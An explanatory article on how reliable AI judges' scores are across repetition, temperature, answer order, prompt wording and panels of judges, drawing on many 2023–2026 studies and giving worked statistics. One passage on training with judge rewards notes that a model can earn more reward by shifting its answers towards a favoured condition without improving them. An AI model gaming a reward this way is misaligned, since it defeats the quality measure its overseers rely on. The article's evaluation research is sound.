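# The Reliability of AI Judges' Scores Across Prompts, Answer Order, Score Levels, Groups, Task Types and Time

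## What is an AI judge, and when does its scoring hold?

An AI judge is a language model instructed to score an answer or choose between answers. The answer may come from another model (a chatbot's reply, a summary, a piece of code) or from a person (such as a pupil's essay). The judge receives the answer with some context, usually the question and a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the answer, C is its context and ŷ is the verdict.

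In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single answer on a scale. In pairwise comparison, it gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

Suppose the question is why ice floats on water. The rubric, or written scoring criteria, gives one point for each of these statements: ice is less dense than liquid water, water expands as it freezes, and the molecules in ice form an open lattice. A pupil writes, "Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than water and floats." The judge should give this answer 2 out of 3.

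Many rubrics are far looser than that. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked their judge for a single rating from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few similar qualities, without defining the difference between a 6 and a 7. They also noted that pairwise comparison becomes harder to scale as systems are added, since ten systems make 45 pairings per question and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scoring requires fewer judgments, but they expected its scores to change more when the judge model changes.

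### Origins and uses

The same 2023 paper gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Human ratings were slow and costly, and the older automatic metrics, which count words shared with a reference text, worked poorly for open-ended questions. On a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. That result did much to win acceptance for AI judges, though GPT-4 is now long out of date.

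Researchers in educational measurement have studied how examiners differ for about a century, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies their vocabulary to models. Raters who rank essays similarly can still differ in severity (how harshly they mark), show halo (a general impression that affects every sub-score) or drift from one occasion to the next. Since the late 1980s, researchers have also been able to estimate each rater's severity alongside each writer's ability, using a statistical model called many-facet Rasch measurement.

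Researchers use AI judges' scores to compare models. Developers also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the judge's standard influences how the trained model behaves. *Rubricon* (2026) describes an experiment that trained the same model twice on 1,204 medical prompts, changing only the source of the reward rubrics. The two resulting models differed in quality at every checkpoint, as measured against experts' rubrics.

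Companies use AI judges to monitor the systems they deploy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed practitioners about how they evaluate deployed AI agents. Of the 31 who answered, 52% used an AI judge and 74% used human checks, with many using both.

Schools have also begun to use AI judges. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, look back on a year of using AI judges in their assessments of pupils' writing. In Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, the education ministry's marking tool drafts feedback that teachers review, edit or reject.

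### The scoring policy

In each of these settings, a scoring policy turns answers into scores. The policy consists of the judge model, its instructions, the rubric, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is), and the method for combining several calls. Two teams can use the same model with different policies. Zheng and colleagues called the judge twice on each pair of answers, reversing the order the second time, and declared a win only if the same answer won both times. A team that called the judge once, in random order, would record wins for pairs that Zheng and colleagues recorded as ties.

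The distinction matters because any part of the policy can change, often without anyone meaning to change the standard. A developer may tidy the prompt, or a provider may retire a model version, while the label on the dashboard stays the same. Whether the standard has also stayed the same is an empirical question that needs to be stated precisely.

### A strict condition and three weaker ones

Let q be the quality of an answer, S the score it receives, and c some circumstance that ought not to matter: the wording of the instructions, the answer's position, the group its writer belongs to, the date. The scoring policy holds across c, in the strict sense, if

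P(S | q, c) = P(S | q).

This means that among answers of equal quality, the distribution of scores does not depend on c. For example, if c is the wording of the judge's prompt, answers that deserve the same mark should have matching score histograms under two different wordings, apart from chance differences.

The condition comes from psychology, where it is called measurement invariance. William Meredith's 1993 definition appears in *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether personality and intelligence tests made for people can measure anything in language models. For AI judges, the answer takes the place of the test-taker and the judge takes the place of the test. The condition allows noise. A judge that gives a certain kind of answer a 6 half the time and a 7 half the time still meets it if the split is the same under every c.

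Few uses need that much. Three weaker conditions cover most of them:

- **Same mean.** E[S | q, c] = E[S | q]. Answers of a given quality get the same average score under every c, although the spread may differ.
- **Same order.** If better answers outscore worse ones on average under one c, they do so under every other. The scale itself may shift or stretch.
- **Same decision.** For a pass mark t, P(S ≥ t | q, c) = P(S ≥ t | q). Answers of a given quality are equally likely to pass under every c.

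The strict condition implies all of these. The same mean implies the same order but not the same decision. Suppose answers of some quality always get a 6 under one wording, while under another half get a 4 and half get an 8. The average is 6 under both, but with a pass mark of 7, none pass under the first wording and half pass under the second.

A leaderboard only requires the judge to keep models in the same order, provided it scored all of them under one condition. If the judge began scoring every answer one point lower in March, it would still rank the models scored that month correctly. Comparing a model scored in February with one scored in March, or tracking a product's average score over time, requires the judge's mean score for the same answers to stay the same.

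Pass marks, release gates and filters on training data all depend on whether a score clears a cutoff. *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, from New Zealand's exam authority, NZQA, describes an automated scorer that uses machine learning and language processing and is related to the prompted judge. The scorer marked over 55,000 scripts in May 2025. NZQA had experienced markers check more than a third of them, all near the pass boundary, where a small error can change a pupil's result.

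When a judge's scores are used as rewards in training, adding the same amount to every score does little harm, because it does not change which answers earn more than others. But if the condition c varies between answers, as length or language does, the mean score at each level of quality must be the same for every value of c. Otherwise the model can earn more reward by shifting its answers towards the favoured condition without improving them.

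### Which changes ought to leave the score alone

All of this assumes that c is irrelevant, as when "evaluate" is replaced with "assess" in the instructions. Adding a criterion is a relevant change, so the score should change. If the rubric for the ice question gains a fourth point for an everyday example, the pupil's answer correctly drops from 2 out of 3 to 2 out of 4.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies edits to an answer by whether they change the correct verdict under the criterion being applied, regardless of their size. Changing two words, from "in this basin" to "in all basins", can turn a sound scientific claim into an overclaim, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not change the correct verdict. Making the tone more formal is relevant if the judge is scoring tone, but not if it is checking whether a claim fits its evidence.

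*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes a narrower view of which edits to its own instructions a judge should withstand. It includes typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, but treats a prompt with a reordered rubric or rephrased sentences as a new instrument that needs its own test. The reason given is that such changes are known to alter models' output substantially. This seems to concede too much, because if a change counts as a new instrument when it moves the scores, the worst failures are excluded from the test by definition. A user who moves "accuracy" from second to first place in an unweighted list has not asked for a different standard. Asking whether the edit changes the correct verdict avoids this problem, though someone has to decide what the correct verdict is.

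### Getting at quality indirectly

Every condition above holds q fixed, but nobody can observe q directly. Expert markers disagree about it, and a rubric captures only part of it. Auditors therefore rely on one of three substitutes for q.

One way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with reference labels, which can be human scores or verdicts that are correct by construction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short science answers by including or omitting statements from a ten-item checklist, which fixed the correct verdict on every item. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, erred on 4.7% of items. Nearly all the errors were absent statements marked as present, which happened for 10.4% of absent statements. The judge missed 0.1% of the statements that were present. Human labels can cover material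 that can't be constructed this way, but they include the humans' own errors.

Another substitute is a pair of matched answers that differ only in some irrelevant respect, so their quality is equal even if nobody knows what it is. Someone still has to confirm that the edit did not affect quality. Chen and colleagues have human annotators decide whether an edit changes the correct verdict, because using a model would mean relying on the kind of judgment being tested.

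The last is a fixed set of answers, scored again with a reworded judging prompt or by a new version of the judge. Because the answers are identical, any systematic change in the scores comes from the scoring policy. The comparison doesn't show which set of scores is more accurate.

A judge can also be tested against other judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does this carefully by estimating the preference between two answers from the other judges on the panel. This works to the extent that the judges do not share errors. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made five judges agree more with one another but not with people, which is a reason to worry about shared errors.

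Statistics that need no labels can mislead in a similar way. Zhu computed KR-20, a classical coefficient for how consistently the items of a test rank people, on the judge's verdicts and got 0.522. The error-free verdicts gave 0.523, so the coefficient reflected a property of the answers, not the judge's reliability. Zhu's rule is that any statement about the judge needs reference labels or deliberately varied wordings.

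### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far scores stay the same when only irrelevant conditions change, and validity is how far they measure the quality they are meant to measure. Scores can be consistent without being valid. For example, a judge that always picks the first of two answers will give the same verdict every time it sees the same pair in the same order, even if the prompt is reworded, but its verdicts carry no information about the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that such a judge would have a perfect test-retest score and the greatest possible position bias, which is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

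Swapping the order of the answers exposes that judge, which is reliable across repetition and wording but not across order. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which conditions the auditor varied. Even then, it cannot establish validity, because a judge that gives every answer a 7 meets the strict condition for every c. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Unreliability, however, does show that some scores are invalid. If the same answer gets a 5 and an 8 under two equivalent wordings, at least one of those scores is wrong.

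Real judges show milder forms of the same gap. Chen and colleagues tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. At the setting used to compare them, the judges kept about 94% of their verdicts after irrelevant edits, but changed their verdicts only 32% of the time after edits that changed the correct verdict. In a study of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, ChatGPT gave fairly similar marks when it got the same essay and prompt again, but its marks predicted the human ones poorly.

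### Percent agreement, correlation and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the reference. It is simple to understand but easy to inflate. GPT-4's 85% agreement in 2023 excluded ties, so random guessing would have scored 50%. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement was 66%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. A judge that scores every answer two points below the reference still correlates perfectly with it, so a high correlation is evidence that the judge puts answers in a similar order, but not that its average score matches. Comparing correlation with agreement on scores can help show why judges differ. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector,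 three judges agreed poorly on some measures, and their rank correlations were about as low as their agreement on scores. Their rankings would have matched well if they had only used the scale differently, so the judges disagreed about which answers were better.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement to expect if judge and reference gave their verdicts independently, each at its usual rate. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are acceptable and a judge passes everything. It agrees with the reference on 80, so a = 0.80. Expected agreement is (1.00 × 0.80) + (0 × 0.20) = 0.80 as well, and kappa is 0. Now take a judge that passes 70 of the 80 acceptable answers and fails 10 of the 20 bad ones. It also agrees 80% of the time, but e is (0.80 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Percent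 agreement cannot tell the two judges apart.

In an NZQA pilot on about 35,000 scripts, the automated scorer and human markers agreed roughly 80% of the time on whether a pupil had passed. Whether that is a good result depends on how many pupils passed and how often two human markers agree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study whose data gave both 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

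Kappa can also be very low when nearly every answer belongs to one class, even if the raters hardly ever differ. If judge and reference each fail 2 answers in 100, and not the same 2, they agree on 96 and kappa is −0.02. For this reason *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its lopsided validation sets and reports alternatives, among them PABAK, a kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias. But with two classes, PABAK is just twice the raw agreement minus one, so it would give the judge that passes everything a respectable 0.60. Zhu's more informative remedy is to report separately how often the judge accepts what it should reject and how often it rejects what it should accept. For the judge that passes everything, those rates are 100% and 0%.

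No single one of these measures covers every use, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning under German law, reports three. It reports rank correlation because its results are used to rank systems, average absolute error because correlation doesn't change when a judge is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount, and kappa to measure agreement on the pass/fail decision, which is central to German grading.

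## How much do scores vary on repetition, and what causes the variation?

The simplest test of a scoring policy is to send the judge the same answers under the same instructions many times and count how often the verdict changes.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge a pair of answers to each of 29 questions from ten categories, including coding, ethics and writing. Each model compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, choosing one answer or declaring a tie. The flip rate for a question, which is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6% across questions and judges.

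Few questions had flip rates near that average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and around three questions in ten never flipped. But 28% of questions had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because ties count as a third outcome.

Two single runs disagree more often than the flip rate. If 20% of a judge's verdicts on a question go against the majority and there are no ties, two runs disagree when exactly one of them gives the minority verdict, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

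Yagubyan also found that a single vote matched the majority verdict from 50 votes 86.6% of the time. Matching that verdict 95% of the time took 11 votes on average. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes.

These figures come from a deliberately hard test, for which Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers. When the same judges scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge would probably flip less often between a good answer and a poor one. Both judges are also small models from 2024 and 2025.

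Random sampling does not explain all the flips, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. A judge with no randomness that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50% under this design.

The majority verdict can also be wrong. If a judge picks the worse answer on 80% of calls, a majority vote of 11 calls will pick it nearly 99% of the time. Yagubyan calculates that a 100-question benchmark would have about 14 "incorrect" outcomes per run, but the experiment had no reference labels, so "incorrect" here means only that the outcome differed from the judge's usual verdict.

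Noise in the scores matters more when the difference under study is smaller. *MÖVE* ran each of its judge-based measures ten times on 200 examples per task. The 95% intervals for the averages were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. They were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

### Temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. At temperature 1, it picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

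A judge that gives the same verdict every time at temperature 0 may still be close to undecided. Suppose it gives answer A a probability of 55% and answer B 45%. At temperature 1 it picks B in about 45% of runs, but at temperature 0 it always picks A, as it would if the probability of A were 99%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes this point. It adds that when a judge reasons before giving a verdict, always taking the most likely token can commit it to an early step that does not reflect the range of conclusions it would otherwise reach.

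Judges have been measured to be much less consistent at higher temperatures. In earlier studies that Norman and colleagues summarise, judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average of the five scores ranked the answers equally well at all three temperatures, but the answers came from three widely separated levels, so they were fairly easy to rank.

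Sunkavalli found something similar with essays. Setting the temperature to 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the repeat variance, depending on the judge, but the average score moved by no more than 9 points in 1,000 between temperature 0 and 0.7. Temperature seems mainly to affect how much a judge's scores vary on repetition, with little effect on how strict the judge is.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical output. In Yagubyan's experiment, it cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, where small rounding differences can change the verdict when two answers are nearly tied. Answer order may also have contributed. One question still had a flip rate of 50%, which a perfectly repeatable judge would also produce if it always chose the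 answer in the same position and the order was still being shuffled.

Caching can also make judges' scores look more repeatable than they are. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent judges the same requests three times through a commercial gateway and found that 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical, because the gateway had stored the first response and returned it again. Anand noticed only because the logs recorded an identifier for each response. Without those identifiers, the study would have estimated the variation between repeats as zero.

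### Averaging repeated calls

The obvious remedy for noise is to call the judge several times and average. How well this works depends on what the calls have in common. Write the score on the k-th call as

S_k = q + b + e_k,

where q is the score the answer deserves, b is an error that recurs on every call, and e_k is noise that differs from call to call. A judge may overlook the same missing step every time (b) while wavering between a 6 and a 7 (e_k). If b has variance σ_b² across answers and the noise has variance σ_e², the error in the average of K calls has variance

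σ_b² + σ_e² / K.

If the shared error has a variance of 0.04 and the noise has a variance of 0.09, a single call has an error variance of 0.13. Averaging three calls reduces it to 0.07, ten to 0.049, and a hundred to 0.0409. More calls can't reduce it below 0.04, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error.

Another way to express the same limit is to ask how many independent calls would be as informative as the K actual ones:

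K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two calls. In the example ρ is 0.04 / 0.13, or about 0.31, so ten calls are worth about 2.7 independent ones.

Taking a majority vote also improves accuracy little when a judge repeats the same errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled one judge several times at temperature 0.7 and took the majority verdict. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation between errors in repeated votes by the same model was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

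Those three numbers are weaker evidence of correlation than they look, because the judge was right less than half the time and five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43. Better evidence comes from all the single-model juries together. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the observed accuracy on LLMBar by a median of 0.078, compared with 0.008 for predictions that allowed for correlation. The largest Qwen3 judge was right on 67.8% of the pairs, and a majority of five independent votes would have been right on about 81%. With a correlation of 0.95, the corrected formula gives about 68%, or no gain.

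Mixing different models helps, but less than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people per item. The judges ran at temperature 0, so there was little sampling noise. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

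Kohli also found that the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On another dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. But picking the best judge requires reference labels, which a team setting up a panel may not have. The nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the panel still beat a judge chosen at random.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat higher figure for a different panel, in which ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Treating their votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85. A significance test that counts 100 comparisons by ten judges as 1,000 independent observations will therefore make the result look far more certain than it is.

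### Variance components

The formula above combines everything that recurs into a single term, b. An auditor has to vary the judge, the wording and the task to learn which of them the shared error comes from. The standard method for this is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational testing in 1972.

The auditor decides what the scores are meant to distinguish, such as students, answers or AI systems. Anything else that could have been different, such as the judge or the task, is called a facet. In a fully crossed design, every judge scores every student's work on every task. Each score is then treated as the sum of an overall average, separate effects for the student, the task and the judge, an effect for each combination of these, and a remainder. The variances of these effects and of the remainder are called variance components.

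Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied this to texts by 30 students of Chinese. Two human raters and seven AI judges scored each text from 0 to 6. The AI judges ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are history, but they show how the calculation works. For the AI judges on two tasks that asked for a story based on pictures, the components were:

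| Source | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Some students write better than others | 0.345 |
| Task | One story is harder than the other | 0.037 |
| Judge | Some judges are stricter overall | 0.036 |
| Student × task | A student does better on one story than on the other | 0.130 |
| Student × judge | Judges disagree about which students are better | 0.094 |
| Task × judge | A judge is stricter on one story than on the other | 0.070 |
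| Remainder | Everything else, including repeat noise | 0.311 |

If the aim is to rank the students, a strict judge or a hard task does no harm, because it lowers everyone's score equally. Only the components that involve the student count as error. For n_t tasks and n_j judges, the error variance of a student's average score is

0.130 / n_t + 0.094 / n_j + 0.311 / (n_t × n_j).

With two tasks and two AI judges, the error variance is 0.190. The generalizability coefficient is the student variance divided by the sum of the student variance and the error variance, or 0.345 / (0.345 + 0.190), which is about 0.65. The two human raters reached 0.755 under the same conditions. With one task and one AI judge, the coefficient falls to 0.39. If the scores decide who passes, the strictness of the judges and the difficulty of the tasks also matter, so the other three variance components are added to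 the error. This lowers the coefficient for two tasks and two AI judges from 0.65 to about 0.59.

This kind of calculation, called a decision study, predicts the reliability of designs that nobody has run yet. Here, each judge scored each text only once, so the calculation can't separate repeat noise from any tendency of a particular judge to misjudge a particular student's text. Separating them requires each judge to score the same text more than once.

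Anand included such repeats in a study of about 350,000 judgments, in which the scores were meant to distinguish AI systems. Nine judges scored 42 systems from 0 to 5. The component that matters most in this design is system × judge, meaning that one judge rates a given system higher than another judge does, relative to the rest. Adding test questions shrinks the other error terms but not this one, so with a single judge the coefficient can never exceed

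σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²),

where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the system × judge variance. On the MT-Bench questions the ceiling was 0.60, well below the customary threshold of 0.80. Under MT-Bench's own prompt and scale, two judges on 30 questions did as well as one judge on 77.

The ceiling depends on which judges the auditor includes and on the scoring format. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current models, the MT-Bench ceiling rose to 0.798 and the ceilings for the other three question sets exceeded 0.80. When judges compared pairs of answers in both orders, the ceiling was 0.986, and one judge was enough. The problem Anand measured therefore applies to pointwise scoring with a rubric, not to every use of an AI judge.

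### Total evaluation error

Messing extends this approach to the whole process that produces a benchmark result and calls the framework total evaluation error, after a similar idea in survey research. Each score is modelled as an overall average plus effects for the item, the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the model, their two-way interactions, and noise. For a proposed design with N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats, and leaving out temperature, the projected variance of the average score is

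σ²_item / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_judge / M
+ σ²_item×wording / NV + σ²_item×judge / NM + σ²_wording×judge / VM
+ σ²_cell / NVM + σ²_noise / NVMR.

The second-to-last term covers more complicated interactions. Extra repeats reduce only the last term. Extra items don't reduce the wording and judge terms, so as a benchmark with one prompt and one judge grows, its error bars narrow around the average for that prompt and judge.

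Messing had three judges decide whether each of 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, was safe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences between the items accounted for 20.8%. A further 16.7% came from judges differing on particular items (the item × judge interaction), and 12.4% from wording affecting judges differently (the wording × judge interaction). Wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%.

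These are shares of the variance of the benchmark's average score, after dividing each component by the numbers in the formula, so they do not describe single verdicts. Repeat noise was large for an individual response, but it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average because the average included so many calls. The breakdown would be very different for a team that uses one call to decide whether to block one response.

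The usual standard error, which divides the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of items, leaves out most of this variation. In Messing's safety data and a second application on political ideology, it was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected one, so the correct error bars were roughly two to three times as wide. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt wording contained the target value only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons.

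The projections also suggest that money is best spent on adding a few wordings and judges. In the safety data, going from one wording and one judge to three of each was projected to cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Whether an error bar should include disagreement between judges depends on the claim. A company that uses the same judge and prompt to compare two releases of its product can leave that disagreement out of its interval. But a claim that a system gives safe responses 94% of the time is about the system, so its interval should allow for the choice of judge. The target in the Chatbot Arena simulation was the average over three judges and five prompt wordings, and a single judge's scores may not match that average. Three judges give only a rough estimate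 of how much judges differ. When Messing dropped each in turn, the combined share of the judge-related terms ranged from 68% to 83%. The framework also cannot show which judge is right, so Messing recommends checking that against labelled examples.

### Coefficients that describe the material

Reliability coefficients depend on how much the scored answers differ as well as on the judge's errors, which is how Zhu's judge and the error-free verdicts could both have a KR-20 of about 0.52. KR-20 is high when answers that satisfy one checklist item also tend to satisfy the others, as happens when some answers are much more complete than others. If every answer has the same chance of including each statement, the items are unrelated and KR-20 will be near zero, even with a perfect judge.

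Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in completeness. KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68. In two other simulations, judges with error rates of 10% and 20% got almost the same coefficient, 0.451 and 0.457, because the second judge scored more varied answers.

The near-perfect match in the real data was partly luck. If the judge's errors had been independent of each other, KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47, but they tended to occur together in the same answers, which pushed it back up. An increase in KR-20 can therefore come from clustered errors.

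The same objection applies to other ratios. Yagubyan reports that 44.7% of the variance in the pointwise scores was noise. Nearly all the answers in that experiment deserved about 9 out of 10, so their quality varied little and noise made up a large share of the variance. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the same judges had scored answers whose quality varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise had stayed the same, its share would have been about 8%. Anand's main measure avoids this problem by expressing error in points. On MT-Bench, with one judge, one run and 30 questions, two systems had to differ by 0.63 points on the five-point scale before the difference could be distinguished from error. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points.

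Repeating the same call does not answer Zhu's objection. In a pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores on two runs, so its repeat reliability was 1.000, and it would have been 1.000 however bad the scores were. Varying the wording of the instructions can reveal instability even in a judge that always gives the same scores under one wording. Zhu recommends that teams reporting a reliability coefficient also report the value that error-free verdicts would give and the spread of the material.

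### Comparison with human markers

People who mark essays are inconsistent too, so AI judges should be compared with them. Yagubyan compares an AI judge's 86% agreement with its own majority to the 81% agreement between different human experts in the 2023 MT-Bench study. But these figures measure different things, because the first is how consistently one judge repeats its own verdicts and the second is how often two people agree.

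*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with three examiners for the Thai bar, the country's qualifying exam for legal practice. Both groups marked the same 15 answers, five to each of three questions, using the question, the official marking regulation and a model answer. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give), was only 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading AI judges.

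Almost all of that gap came from one question. On the other two combined, examiners and AI judges both had an alpha of 0.75. On the question that caused the gap, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation does not specify how serious that omission is. One examiner treated the reasoning as unusable and gave three such answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. With only 15 answers, the figures are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

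When the three AI judges rescored the answers three times at temperature 0, their alphas across runs were 0.998, 0.945 and 0.877. No examiner marked the same answer twice, so the study has no human figure for comparison. The strict examiner gave low marks to all three disputed answers, which looks more like a settled reading of the regulation than noise. Anand compared repeat consistency using a matched design and found that AI judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were, and far more consistent than crowd workers.

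A judge that scores consistently on repetition may still disagree with other judges. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of answers the same score in all three runs at temperature 0, but its alpha with a second AI judge was 0.627.

AI judges can also agree closely with one another without covering the range of defensible marks. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 AI judges mark the 15 answers. On the three disputed answers, 22 of the judges gave average marks of 5 or more, in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three fell in between, and the last averaged 2.33 but did not follow the strict reading consistently. An average over all 26 would look precise but leave out the strict reading, which the regulation allows.

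## Does rewording the instructions change the score?

Most of the tests described so far used the same instructions each time. In practice, developers edit the instructions, for example by fixing a typo, reversing the order of the rubric or adding a reference answer, and they expect a score of 4 to mean the same as before.

These edits are of three kinds:

- **Surface edits** change the text but not the request. Examples are typos, extra line breaks, synonyms and rephrased sentences.
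- **Changes of layout** present the same standard differently. The prompt may describe the scores from 5 down to 1, label them with letters instead of numbers, or include a reference answer.
- **Changes to the criteria** alter what earns a mark.

Scores should move when the criteria change, so only surface edits and changes of layout test reliability.

It can be hard to tell whether an edit changes only the wording of a prompt or also its criteria. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat "Is the response understandable?" as equivalent to asking whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". But a response that makes sense only on a second reading is arguably understandable without being easy to comprehend. Annotators who compared pairs of the study's prompts gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for requesting the same evaluation.

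### The graded response model

If an answer gets a 3 under one wording and a 4 under another, the second wording may be more lenient, or it may just distinguish good answers from bad ones less sharply. Choi and colleagues separate these possibilities with the graded response model, a 1969 method for analysing test questions marked on a scale. Each wording takes the place of a test question, and each answer takes the place of a test-taker. The probability that answer j scores k or higher under wording p is

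P(Y_pj ≥ k | θ_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk))).

Here θ_j is the latent quality of the answer, which is the same under every wording. The threshold β_pk is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring k or higher. The discrimination α_p controls how steeply that chance rises as quality passes the threshold. Each wording has its own thresholds and discrimination.

Suppose an answer has θ = 0.5 and a wording has α = 2, with thresholds of −0.5, 0.8 and 1.8 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. The chance of at least a 3 is 88% and the chance of at least a 4 is 35%, so the chance of exactly a 3 is 53%. The chance of exactly a 4 is 29%. If a synonym lowers the threshold for a 4 from 0.8 to 0.2 and changes nothing else, the chance of a 3 drops to 24% and the chance of a 4 rises to 58%, so the same answer's most likely score goes from 3 to 4.

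The model estimates θ from the judge's own scores, so θ is quality as that judge rates it. If a judge overrates long answers under every wording, those answers get a high θ and the bias does not show up as inconsistency.

Choi and colleagues tested seven judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama 4 models, at temperature 0. They made three edited versions of each prompt: one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms. The judges scored summaries, dialogue, chatbot replies and AI-generated or AI-edited images.

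The study measures prompt consistency with C_V. For each wording, the researchers group the answers by the score they received and calculate how much θ varies within the groups, on average. C_V is the standard deviation of that figure across wordings, divided by its mean. They consider values below 0.1 acceptable.

For text, C_V was usually below 0.30 and sometimes below 0.10. For images, it ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so no judge met the threshold on any image task. Gemini 2.5 Flash was below 0.30 on all but one text criterion, but at least 1.00 on all six image measures. Larger models were usually more consistent on text, but not on images.

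Choi and colleagues conclude that judging images is inherently more sensitive to wording than judging text. But the rating scales may explain part of the gap. The image tasks used eleven-point scales and the text tasks used scales of two to five points, and a scale with more points has more boundaries between scores that a rewording can shift.

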